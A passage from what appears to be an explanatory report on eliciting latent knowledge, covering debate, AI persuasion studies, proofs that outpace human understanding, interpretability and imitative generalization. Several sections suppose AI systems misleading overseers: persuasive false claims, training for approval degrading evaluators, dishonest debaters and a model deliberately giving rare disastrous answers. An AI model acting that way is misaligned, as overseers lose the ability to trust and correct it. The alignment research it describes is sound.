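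Sinha and colleagues (2025), cited by Recchia and colleagues, found something similar in programming. Language models often couldn't show that a subtly wrong program fails, even on problems they could solve from scratch. Critiques and debate depend on what a model can put into words, so it is hard to use them to recover what the model knows but can't explain. The assistant could still report its verdict alone, but people would then have to decide how far to trust it. Jain and colleagues' raters trusted verdicts too much whenever they came with reasons or a confidence score.

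People also may not improve on a model that writes good critiques. Jain and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, did better than individual people. People who worked with CriticGPT did not do better than CriticGPT alone.

### Whether a changed mind is a better-informed one

All these methods work by changing what people believe, and AI systems have become very good at that. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

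The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In another experiment, the AI increased donations to a children's charity, relative to a neutral chat, by over three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

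The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote about 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to a human debater's length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people changed their minds, and the number of accurate claims for 75%.

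The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up. People's feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones. So an overseer who feels better informed after a conversation has little reason to trust that feeling.

The changes in opinion also faded. Five to ten months later, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals again. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. People may still have learned something, then forgotten it or heard good arguments on the other side. But someone who labels a plan would normally do it right after hearing the AI's case, when its influence is greatest.

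Policy opinions have no answer key, so the experiments can't show whether the AI made anyone's judgement worse. They also involved one persuader and no opponent, which makes them closer to consultancy than to debate. Khan and colleagues found that persuasive skill helped judges in debates and hurt them in consultancies, which suggests that an opponent makes a large difference. A length limit, such as the 100 words per turn that Carro and colleagues allowed, might also help by removing the advantage of making more claims than anyone can check, but it would leave less room to explain something difficult.

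Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a model to win evaluators' approval can make those evaluators less accurate. This is a risk for any scheme that rewards assistants for convincing the people they are supposed to teach.

### Knowledge the judge would first have to learn

These experiments mostly measured the judges' verdicts, but the vault's operator would need a working knowledge of the memory fault. Only a few of the studies come close to testing what people learned.

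The subject areas in Recchia and colleagues' experiment required unfamiliar knowledge, but a small piece of it could often be enough to answer a question. In one question, participants had to choose which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences differed in a single word, which the AI claimed meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other, so a participant mainly had to look up two words. The researchers scored the answers and did not report whether anyone could translate a new sentence afterwards.

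Carro and colleagues came closer by testing some judges on a different question from the one they had seen debated. A judge who believed that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed might read a debate about American policy on them in the 1970s, and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who had revised the underlying belief should get this right too. Judges scored 58.4% on such questions, up from 50.6% before the debate. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carried over, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range for the final score runs from 49% to 67%. The test also came straight after the debate, and judges needed no new concepts to revise the belief.

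Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment answered all their assisted questions before the unassisted ones, so anything they had learned in 100 conversations with the model could have helped them later. Without the model, they still scored only 57.2% on the exam questions. However, nobody had tested them before the conversations, and the questions covered so many subjects that learning about one would seldom help with another.

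Jain and colleagues' study gives clearer evidence of lasting improvement, though not of the kind ARC needs. As the pool of raters gained practice, the accuracy of individual raters without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, the quotations that had once helped them made no significant difference, and seeing the AI's full analysis with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Only some of the raters had worked with AI help in between, and the comparison doesn't separate what they learned from the AI from what they learned by checking hundreds of facts. They had probably become better at looking things up, a skill they already had in some form.

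A direct test would be to teach people a concept that a model uses and they lack, then take the assistant away and give them new cases that require the concept. One small study of chess grandmasters has done this. For the vault, researchers would also need to wait some weeks before testing and include cases in which the assistant had left out the part of the lesson that mattered.

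## Protein structure and mathematics: results ahead of explanation

ARC's researchers supported their objection about gradient descent with a guess that learning to explain why a protein folds as it does might be much harder than learning to predict its shape. Biologists already have good predictors of protein shape. In mathematics, AI systems produced hundreds of proofs in the autumn of 2026, faster than anyone could read them. In both fields, people can often confirm a result before they understand it, by measuring a protein in a laboratory or checking a proof with a program. The time between confirming a result and understanding it gives some idea of how far explanation lags.

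### What AlphaFold leaves out

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a compact shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts where the atoms end up from the amino acid sequence, with a confidence score for each part. It learned from structures measured in laboratories and draws heavily on comparisons with related proteins. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together across many species, they probably touch in the folded shape, because a change at one has to be matched by a change at the other.

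A regularity like this predicts where two parts of the chain end up, but not how they got there. An explanation of folding would also cover the order in which the parts come together, the forces that move them and the time it takes. AlphaFold's output includes none of these. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) tested whether such programs had learned the folding route anyway. They compared the intermediate shapes that the programs produce with experimental evidence about folding. The shapes held some information about the route, but predicted it less well than a trivial rule based on features such as the length of the chain. The shapes were also uncorrelated with measured folding rates.

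This supports half of ARC's guess, because a model can predict the shape very well without explaining folding. The other half is about the resources required, and testing it would require comparing AlphaFold with a model that explains folding. The case also differs from the vault, where the predictor uses the fact that the diamond is gone, so a reporter could in principle pass that fact on. If AlphaFold never represents the folding route, it has no latent knowledge of that route, and even a perfect direct translator could not explain the folding.

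### Reading the features of biological models

Researchers have had more success in finding out what related models do represent. Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids, and genome models learn to predict DNA. Inside such a model, each position in the sequence becomes a list of numbers, and a single number usually responds to many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list, x, as a much longer list of features, f, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

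f = ReLU(Wx + b),  x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, so only a few are active at any position. Researchers then look at the sequences that activate a feature and try to name what those sequences have in common.

Simon and Zou (2025), in *InterPLM*, applied the method to the protein language model ESM-2. They found features that matched binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains, many more than they found among the model's individual neurons. Other features followed a consistent pattern but matched nothing in the databases. Some features indicated labels that were missing from the databases. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, found features for the boundaries between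 coding and non-coding stretches of genes, for elements of protein structure and for viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. Both models had learned from raw sequences, without these labels.

A match with a database shows that the method finds something real, but it is something people already knew. For learning something new from the model, the features without a match matter most. The name a researcher gives one of these features is a hypothesis, and confirming it may take a laboratory experiment. Training the autoencoder usually takes far less compute than training the model it is applied to, so most of the work of explanation comes afterwards, one feature at a time. The method also leaves a remainder, x − x̂, and the model may use information in it that no feature captures.

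Naming a feature after the closest human concept carries a further risk. A feature that coincides with binding sites in every known protein might actually represent some chemical property that usually accompanies them. Both names fit the data until someone finds a protein where the property and the binding sites don't occur together, just as the two reporters agree until someone tampers with the camera.

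### The October release

In mathematics, a computer can confirm that a proof is correct. People or AI systems can write proofs in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against basic logical rules. People still have to find out whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means, and why the theorem is true.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, grouped into 372 families of related papers. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI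 publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Errors were found within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

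The manuscripts also varied in how much a reader could learn from them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of them as AI slop. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his own favourite problems.

Experts made much faster progress with the most famous result, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function, except some well-understood ones, have real part exactly 1/2. These zeros carry detailed information about how the prime numbers are distributed. The *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* requires only that none has a real part above some fixed boundary lower than 1. As kwnorton (2026) explains in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, one manuscript puts the boundary at 7/8 and another at 11/12. By symmetry, the first would confine the zeros to a strip between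 1/8 and 7/8, whereas the full hypothesis places them all on a single line.

By 19 October, thirteen days after the release, experts had worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). It connected old concepts, although mathematicians had expected a proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". On 22 October he said he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it.

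They had advantages that readers of the other manuscripts lacked. The proof used techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had helped to develop, and someone had edited the 11/12 paper to make it more readable. The case suggests that explanation can be quick when experts already know all the concepts and only the connections between them are new. It is much weaker evidence about proofs that use unfamiliar concepts.

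Specialists' attention is also limited. Suppose five specialists needed two weeks to understand each of the 372 families. That would take 3,720 person-weeks, or about 80 working years. If each family contained one average result, the model would have spent 1,116 hours thinking. The figures for the specialists are invented, and an hour of their time doesn't cost the same as an hour of ChatGPT Pro. But the model can clearly produce proofs much faster than specialists can understand them.

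Sometimes outsiders cannot learn from a result because it has not been released. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, part of the foundations of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. The company's secrecy is not evidence of how hard the proof is to explain.

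### A checked proof of something else

A Lean proof can also lead readers to trust an accompanying paper that the proof may not cover. On 8 September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The company published a paper with a Lean proof. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. That is 19% more time, which would be a modest overhead by ARC's standards. But no one had yet shown that the Lean check applied to the explanation in the paper.

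Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that it didn't. They begin with an example that anyone can follow. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

The theorem says that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. At x = 0 this product is −1, while p(0) is 1, so the factorisation is wrong. The model returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, but the written proof was still wrong.

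The Navier-Stokes paper has subtler mismatches. One of its lemmas bounds the solution N⁻¹F of an equation in terms of the input F. The subscripts below give the number of derivatives that each side controls:

Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean version needs control of one more derivative of F, so it proves a weaker statement. Elsewhere, the Lean code uses a different argument from the paper's and reaches a different bound. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suggested its models may have found two distinct proofs.

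The result should worry anyone who hopes to learn from a model's explanations, even though nothing suggests that the model was concealing anything. The Lean code guarantees the theorem, but people read the paper to learn why it is true. A reader who trusted the paper because the code had passed would rely on an explanation that nobody had checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method can guarantee a faithful translation. Mathematical prose is often ambiguous, and they argue that resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop and which no algorithm can solve in every case. Their argument covers all possible texts, so it is a worst-case result like those that ARC looks for. People may still manage to check a particular paper, and AI can help with that too. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra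 which lemma they suspected, it took less than three and a half minutes to find the discrepancy and point to the relevant lines in both documents. A mathematician could then check those lines, much as the participants in the reading experiments looked for a quotation in the story.

### A proof that nobody fully understands

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model, Claude. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that day that he released it as 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable proof alongside. Some reports say the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later apologised for a joke about that number, so the figure may not mean much.

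The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, certified the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) compares their checks with four questions Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted eight days before the announcement. Buzzard asked whether the formal statement means the same as the ordinary mathematical one, whether the code runs through Lean without errors, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof depends on a bug in Lean's kernel.

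The first question most needs a human reader. Suppose someone proves in Lean that every plan in a certain set leaves the vault's diamond in place. If a mistake in the definitions has left the set empty, the theorem is true but doesn't show that any plan keeps the diamond in place. This kind of mistake was easy to rule out for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained a definition that Alpöge had not written. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* notes that the definition fits on one line. If a less famous result has no such definition, someone has to read and understand the new ones. When Buzzard wrote, more than a month after the October release, nobody had run his last two tests on many of the released results.

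Several independently written checkers also accepted the Riemann proof, one of them in 28 minutes. Running them was a sensible precaution, since in the summer of 2026 a bug in Lean's kernel had briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another well-known open problem, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*.

The Riemann proof arrived in a form that computers could check, and they had checked it by the next day. Checking used to take far longer. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure it was right. Hales then led a project to check the proof by computer. The project ran from January 2003 to August 2014.

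Understanding the proof has taken longer. The Hong Kong site unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft explanation of its methods by 22 November. But IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in early December James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said no human yet fully understood the proof. That includes Alpöge, who had steered Claude towards a promising approach, after which Claude made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

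It is too early to say how much work it will take to explain the Riemann proof, and the length of its code is a poor guide. In September, Claude formalised Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about 13 million lines of Lean. At the same ratio, the Riemann proof's 17 million lines would correspond to a paper of about 170 pages. The comparison is rough, because Wiles could rely on a large literature that the formal proof had to include, and nobody knows whether the Riemann proof can be written as concisely. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively, perhaps at once. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team had already reduced it to some 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, but does not name the team, so the claim needs confirmation. The reduction would suggest that much of the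 original length came from the way Claude had written the proof, though even a short formal proof may be hard to understand.

AI may also speed up the reading. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the same hypothesis without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems that AI models had helped them find. Masullo had said the draft was incomplete, so some of these may have been gaps he knew about. Finding a fault is easier than explaining a sound proof, but both require following the argument.

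The lag in mathematics is less dangerous than the lag ARC describes. Once the checkers have accepted the Riemann proof and people have confirmed its statement, people can label the theorem "true" without learning any of the ideas behind it. In the vault, no such checker can confirm that the diamond is still there. The owner would need to understand the memory fault to give the right label, so a delay of even a few weeks could matter.

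### Predictions that may have no short explanation

So far the explanations have seemed slow to find, but some may not exist in any form a person could use. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram gives a reason to expect this. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find out what it will do is, in effect, to carry out all its steps. Even someone who knows every rule governing such a process has no quicker way to learn the outcome.

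Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Some very simple rules produce patterns with no apparent order. Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one automaton to predict the second half of each pattern from the first. It usually succeeded with simple patterns but got complicated ones only vaguely right. The network was small, so the experiment illustrates his argument without proving it. The argument rests on a general principle about computation that Wolfram proposes and others need not accept.

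Irreducibility is a limited threat to the vault's owner, because the predictor can't skip the steps of a process that allows no shortcuts either. Wolfram adds that every irreducible process contains "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that can be predicted with limited effort, and that science mostly studies these. If AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating the motion of its atoms, the shape must lie in such a pocket, though the route by which the protein folds may not.

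But a shortcut that works for a network may be useless to a person. A model might predict a protein's shape from a million weak correlations, which together take far less computation than simulating the atoms. A person could have the whole list and still be unable to explain why the protein folds as it does. Wolfram's argument does not rule this out, because a pocket of reducibility need not be simple enough for a person to understand.

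### Mistaking a result for an explanation

People may also stop looking for an explanation too early. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, *Nature*, 2024) argues that AI tools can make scientists believe they understand more than they do. A researcher with an accurate predictor may mistake its accuracy for an understanding of the phenomenon. Researchers in a field may also favour the questions their AI tools can answer and think they have explored everything worth asking. Messeri and Crockett worry that scientists could then produce more research but understand less.

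Mathematicians' response to the Riemann proof is some evidence against this. The Lean community certified that the proof was correct but left explaining its ideas to later work, and Alpöge said he had not mastered the mathematics around it. Terence Tao of UCLA ranked the three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well "digested" they were, and placed the Riemann proof at the undigested end. Mathematicians have long distinguished between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why, and the difference is obvious when the proof is a Lean file that no one has read.

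The danger seems greater when the output looks like an explanation. The Navier-Stokes paper reads like an account of the checked proof, and a feature labelled "binding site" reads like a discovery about the model. The persuasion experiments also give little reason to trust a scientist's feeling of having understood.

A better test of an explanation is whether people can apply it to something new. A biologist who understands a feature should be able to design two nearly identical proteins, only one of which activates it. In the announcement that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he expects his method to also settle the broader Extended Riemann Hypothesis. Similarly, a mathematician who understands the proof should be able to say, without asking Claude, which steps carry over and which need a new idea.

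## Having humans adopt the predictor's own model

If understanding something means being able to apply it to new cases, developers could search for explanations by giving people different pieces of information and keeping whichever one led to the best predictions. Christiano and colleagues proposed this kind of search as their next strategy after AI-assisted science.

Because gradient descent may find better models than science does, the new strategy uses it to improve the human's own model. Developers search for the change to the human's Bayes net that most improves the human's predictions, using roughly the resources that the unaligned benchmark would have needed. The human adopts this change, operates the vault with help from AI assistants, and labels what happens.

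In the earlier example, each explanation took 5 units of computation, so 100 units would cover only 20 of the predictor's 100 regularities. If the search can find regularities in a form that people can use, at 1 unit each, the same 100 units would cover all of them. The human could then correctly label cases that a reporter limited to the results of ordinary science would get wrong.

### The search for Z

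Christiano proposed the method, *imitative generalization* or "learning the prior", in 2020, about a month after he wrote about inaccessible information. Barnes explained a simpler version in 2021, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. It has three steps:

1. Define a space of possible changes to the human's model. Each change is some information, Z.
2. Train a model to imitate the predictions that a person would make if they were given Z.
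3. Search for the Z that gives the most accurate predictions, with a penalty for information that people find implausible.

Christiano later clarified that a "change to the Bayes net" means any information that would lead a person to alter their predictions, since nobody has a diagram of the person's beliefs. The method also has no inference rule of its own, so the developers ask the person what follows from Z. Exact inference is impractical even in quite simple models, but people seem to manage a tolerable approximation.

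The search maximises

log Pₕ(Z) + Σᵢ log Pₕ(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z)

Here xᵢ is a past situation, yᵢ is what happened next, and Pₕ is the human's judgment of how probable something is. As *notes on learning the prior* explains, if the past cases are independent, it follows from Bayes' rule that the winning Z is the one the human would consider most probable if they could study all the data themselves. They never have to, because they consider only one case at a time.

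Suppose Z is the claim that a certain pattern of commands corrupts the camera's memory and freezes the picture. The numbers here are invented. The human gives Z prior odds of 1 in 1,000, which is a penalty of 6.9 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). Without Z, the human can only guess whether the picture froze in each of 50 past runs with similar commands, so they give each actual outcome a probability of 0.5, which rises to 0.9 with Z.

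Gain in accuracy: 50 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 29.4

Net gain: 29.4 − 6.9 = 22.5

The search therefore adopts Z. The evidence has moved the odds from 1 in 1,000 to almost 6 billion to 1 in favour. Twelve such runs would have been enough to outweigh the human's initial doubt.

The human's prior matters when different explanations fit equally well. Suppose that, by coincidence, the rule "the picture freezes when the number of commands is divisible by seven" fits the same 50 runs. If the human gives this rule a prior probability of one in a billion, that subtracts 20.7 nats and leaves a net gain of only 8.7, so the memory fault scores higher. A network trained on the runs alone might learn either rule.

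Barnes gives a similar example with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the training data stands on snow, so a network might learn that white pixels in the lower half of the picture mean "husky". A person would find it more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and would recognise one on grass.

Once the vault's operator has Z, they can stage and label thefts that use the memory fault. To label the bad plan from the earlier example, which someone else designed, they would also need to know that the plan usually removes the diamond.

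The search might be slow to find this second fact. Someone who knows about the fault expects the camera to show a diamond in 99.8% of runs of the plan, while the predictor expects it in 98.1%. Changing the human's figure to the predictor's improves the average score by only 0.026 nats per run. If the human also gives this fact prior odds of 1 in 1,000, it takes about 270 runs to outweigh their doubt. A fact can matter a great deal for the diamond and still barely improve a score that depends only on predicting the camera. Other data, such as inspections of the vault, would help if the tampering had not affected them too.

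Christiano also wanted Z to be able to express uncertainty, for example by saying that some quantity lies between 2 and 3. The penalty then measures how far Z moves the person's whole range of beliefs from where they started, instead of how improbable a single claim is. If the penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure that distance, the best Z represents the person's full updated beliefs, not just the hypothesis they find most likely.

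### Imitating the person who uses Z

The search would take far too long if people had to judge every candidate. Comparing a million versions of Z on 50 runs would require 50 million human predictions. Developers therefore collect a sample of people's judgments and train one model to imitate their predictions and another to imitate their views on how plausible each Z is. As the search moves to new candidates, developers collect more judgments and retrain both models. People may find it easier to say which of two versions is more plausible than to give either a probability.

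After the search, people use the winning Z to judge a random sample of the new cases that the developers care about. A final model learns to imitate these judgments, so it still imitates humans, but ones who have the information in Z. The new cases may differ greatly from the data used in the search, but people use Z to reason from one to the other. The final model only has to judge more cases like those that people have labelled.

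This protects average performance better than it prevents rare failures. Suppose people label 1,000 plans and the model then judges 10,000 more. A model that deliberately gives a disastrous answer one time in 10,000 has a 90% chance of giving none during training and a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano accepted that developers would need other methods to find such failures. He argued that without the knowledge in Z, they might not recognise a disastrous answer when they saw one.

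A simpler proposal is to have a model explain its predictions and to penalize explanations that people find suspicious. But the explanation might have little to do with how the model reached its prediction, much as parts of the Navier-Stokes paper did not match the checked code. In imitative generalization, Z is scored on the predictions people make with it, so it can't score well just by sounding convincing.

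### When Z is too large to read

Christiano's first example of Z was a few pages of background material, with some forecasting methods and estimates. That might be enough if the data follow a few simple laws, but a predictor may rely on far more information. Suppose Z needed one word for each parameter of a network with 100 billion parameters. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need over 3,300 years to finish it.

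Christiano's solution was to let AI assistants use Z for the person. Two assistants could debate what to predict if everything in Z is true, quoting only the relevant passages. Z could then be as large as a library, and another model could generate its text on request. For the vault, the assistants might quote two sentences about the camera's memory and leave out everything about the doors.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes discussed how imitative generalization could extend debate to more questions. A debater whose judgment comes from a huge body of data may have to bring much of it into the argument, but with Z, the debater can quote a conclusion that the search has already tested against the data. Barnes thought that debate alone would need a ridiculous amount of computation to answer some of the same questions. However, the person has to trust the assistants to quote the right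 passages, so the problems with training honest assistants remain.

Christiano later became less optimistic about having a model generate an enormous Z, partly because of obfuscated arguments. He came to think that Z would need to reflect the structure of the unaligned network. In *learning the smooth prior*, Irving similarly suspected that Z would end up being the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

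Barnes considered a version in which Z is a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. A note might say that one neuron responds to a dog's ears. A blind person could classify photographs by running the network and reading which features it found. With a Z made only of text, they would have to work through each picture pixel by pixel.

The notes might be wrong, though. The label "husky detector" for what is really a snow detector fits the training photographs as well as a correct label does. Humans are supposed to use their prior to reject the wrong label, because it would seem odd for the network to recognise a husky without using its ears, tail or coat. To do this, they must understand the network well enough to notice what is odd. If Z is always an annotated network, the method may become a form of *microscope AI*, in which people study a trained network to learn from it.

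### The cost of predicting through a human

In imitative generalization, a network has to learn what a person would predict from x after reading Z, which may be harder than learning what usually follows from x, as in ordinary training. One reader of ARC's report suggested that this alone could make the strategy uncompetitive. Searching for Z might also be harder than training a network directly, and the search and the learning of human predictions could interfere with each other because each depends on the other's current state.

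Christiano suggested some ways to make this less demanding. The imitator only has to be accurate for versions of Z close to the current one, and people could guide the search by proposing hypotheses or small changes. A model could learn to imitate these proposals and represent each as a short list of numbers. The search would then adjust those numbers instead of rewriting a long text. He thought this could plausibly be easier than searching over neural networks, but nobody had shown that it was.

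In the invented example, the search alone uses 100 units, so a developer who also had to train a separate predictor would use twice as many units as the benchmark requires. As with AI-assisted science, the method can be competitive only if its result predicts well enough to replace the predictor.

Christiano worried that even a person with an excellent Z might predict less well than someone who had spent years practising on the data. People often recognise dog breeds without being able to say how, so Barnes suggested adding diagrams to Z. But diagrams may also fail to capture the many faint patterns that a network combines.

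Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that all these technical difficulties could be solved. They still rejected the strategy as a complete solution because the best model might not contain familiar concepts such as "diamond".

### How plausible is a whole library?

A person may be able to judge whether one sentence about the camera is plausible. The objective also requires a probability for all of Z together, which is much harder to judge when Z contains thousands of related claims.

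Irving illustrates this with sentences about huskies. Suppose a person gives a 90% probability to "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". Three rewordings of this sentence add almost no further risk of error, so the probability that all four are true is still about 90%. If the person treated the sentences as independent, they would get 66%. But adding an unrelated claim about tomatoes, also with a 90% probability, lowers the probability that all the claims are true to about 81%.

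The difference becomes much larger with more sentences. For 10,000 claims that are each 99% likely to be true, the joint log prior is about −100 nats if the claims are independent, but only −0.01 if they are all rewordings of one claim. If Z improved predictions by 29.4 nats, that would not outweigh the prior penalty in the first case but easily would in the second. The person can't solve this by sorting the claims into separate topics, because a language model can produce a series of sentences that leads gradually from huskies to tomatoes.

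Rohin Shah, who discussed the problem with Irving, suggested using debate. Suppose one debater says that Z has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and the other says 10⁻²⁴. They divide Z into two halves and find which half they disagree about. They keep dividing the part they disagree about until they reach a single sentence.

Irving doubted that the last step would be easy, because the judge would have to estimate how likely the sentence is given everything else in Z, which might still be as large as a library. Shah thought the debaters could quote the relevant parts, as they would with any other large source. Irving answered that neither of them could say what such a debate would look like, and that this was some evidence that a workable version might not exist.

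Irving hoped people might be able to estimate the probability of Z from small groups of statements. *Notes on learning the prior* uses a four-sided die to show why this can fail. In a slightly altered version of that example, statement A is that the die shows 1 or 2, and B is that it shows 1 or 3. The table compares two possibilities for C.

| | C says "1 or 4" | C says "2 or 3" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each statement | 1/2 | 1/2 |
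| Probability of any two together | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Probability of all three together | 1/4 | 0 |

A judge who looked only at single statements and pairs could not tell the two cases apart, although the three statements in the second case can never all be true. A dishonest debater could use the pairs to defend an impossible Z. A judge who looked at larger groups would catch the problem here, but similar examples exist for groups of any size.

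Irving replied that the assumption might not have to hold exactly. Computer calculations contain rounding errors, but some methods keep those errors within known limits that even a very intelligent opponent can't find an input to break. If researchers understood how estimates from small groups go wrong, they might allow a similar safety margin. He still wasn't sure that the method would work.

Evan Hubinger suggested checking consistency across debates. For example, an assistant might support economic stimulus in one debate by assuming that supply responds strongly to prices, then support a higher minimum wage in another by assuming the opposite. If an opponent could point out what the assistant would have said in the other debate, the judge would see the contradiction. Hubinger acknowledged that this wouldn't help if an inconsistency was spread over too many claims to show a person briefly.

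Another, more basic worry is that people are bad at judging unfamiliar scientific claims before they see the evidence. Defenders of the method answer that people with AI help could adopt the network's prior wherever they considered it better than their own. People would still need a way to compare the two priors, which may be difficult for claims they don't understand.

### Attempts to use the method

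Nobody appears to have published an experiment that runs the full procedure with human participants, a search for Z and a final test on new cases. In 2021, Barnes called it "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists it as one possible way to avoid relying entirely on better human supervision, citing Christiano's proposal and Barnes's explanation.

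Researchers have tested something like the search on a small scale by having language models propose hypotheses in ordinary words. Some combined these hypotheses with Bayesian inference to model how people learn concepts. With about 50 hypotheses, their model could account for how people generalised. This result makes a search over written hypotheses more plausible for simple concepts, but it doesn't test whether people could use a Z as complex as a modern network.

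*On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024) gives a reason for caution about using language models to propose Z. Models proposed hypotheses for classification tasks on five datasets. Removing the labelled examples from their prompts made little difference to how well the hypotheses performed, and sometimes improved performance. The models seem to have relied mainly on what they had learned in training. The data still helped when the researchers used them to select and refine hypotheses.

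A language model might therefore suggest the vault's memory fault if it had read about similar faults, and past runs could then confirm it. If nobody had written about that kind of fault, the model might never propose it, even when given the evidence. The search can select only from proposed hypotheses, so it would need a better source of proposals to find the knowledge that concerns ARC most.

Christiano and colleagues also thought imitative generalization might be useful alongside penalties on a reporter's computing time and inconsistency. They thought stronger penalties of this kind might force even a bad reporter to work out the direct translation as one step towards its answers. But the reporter might then mix the translation with tricks that lowered its loss in training but gave false answers elsewhere.

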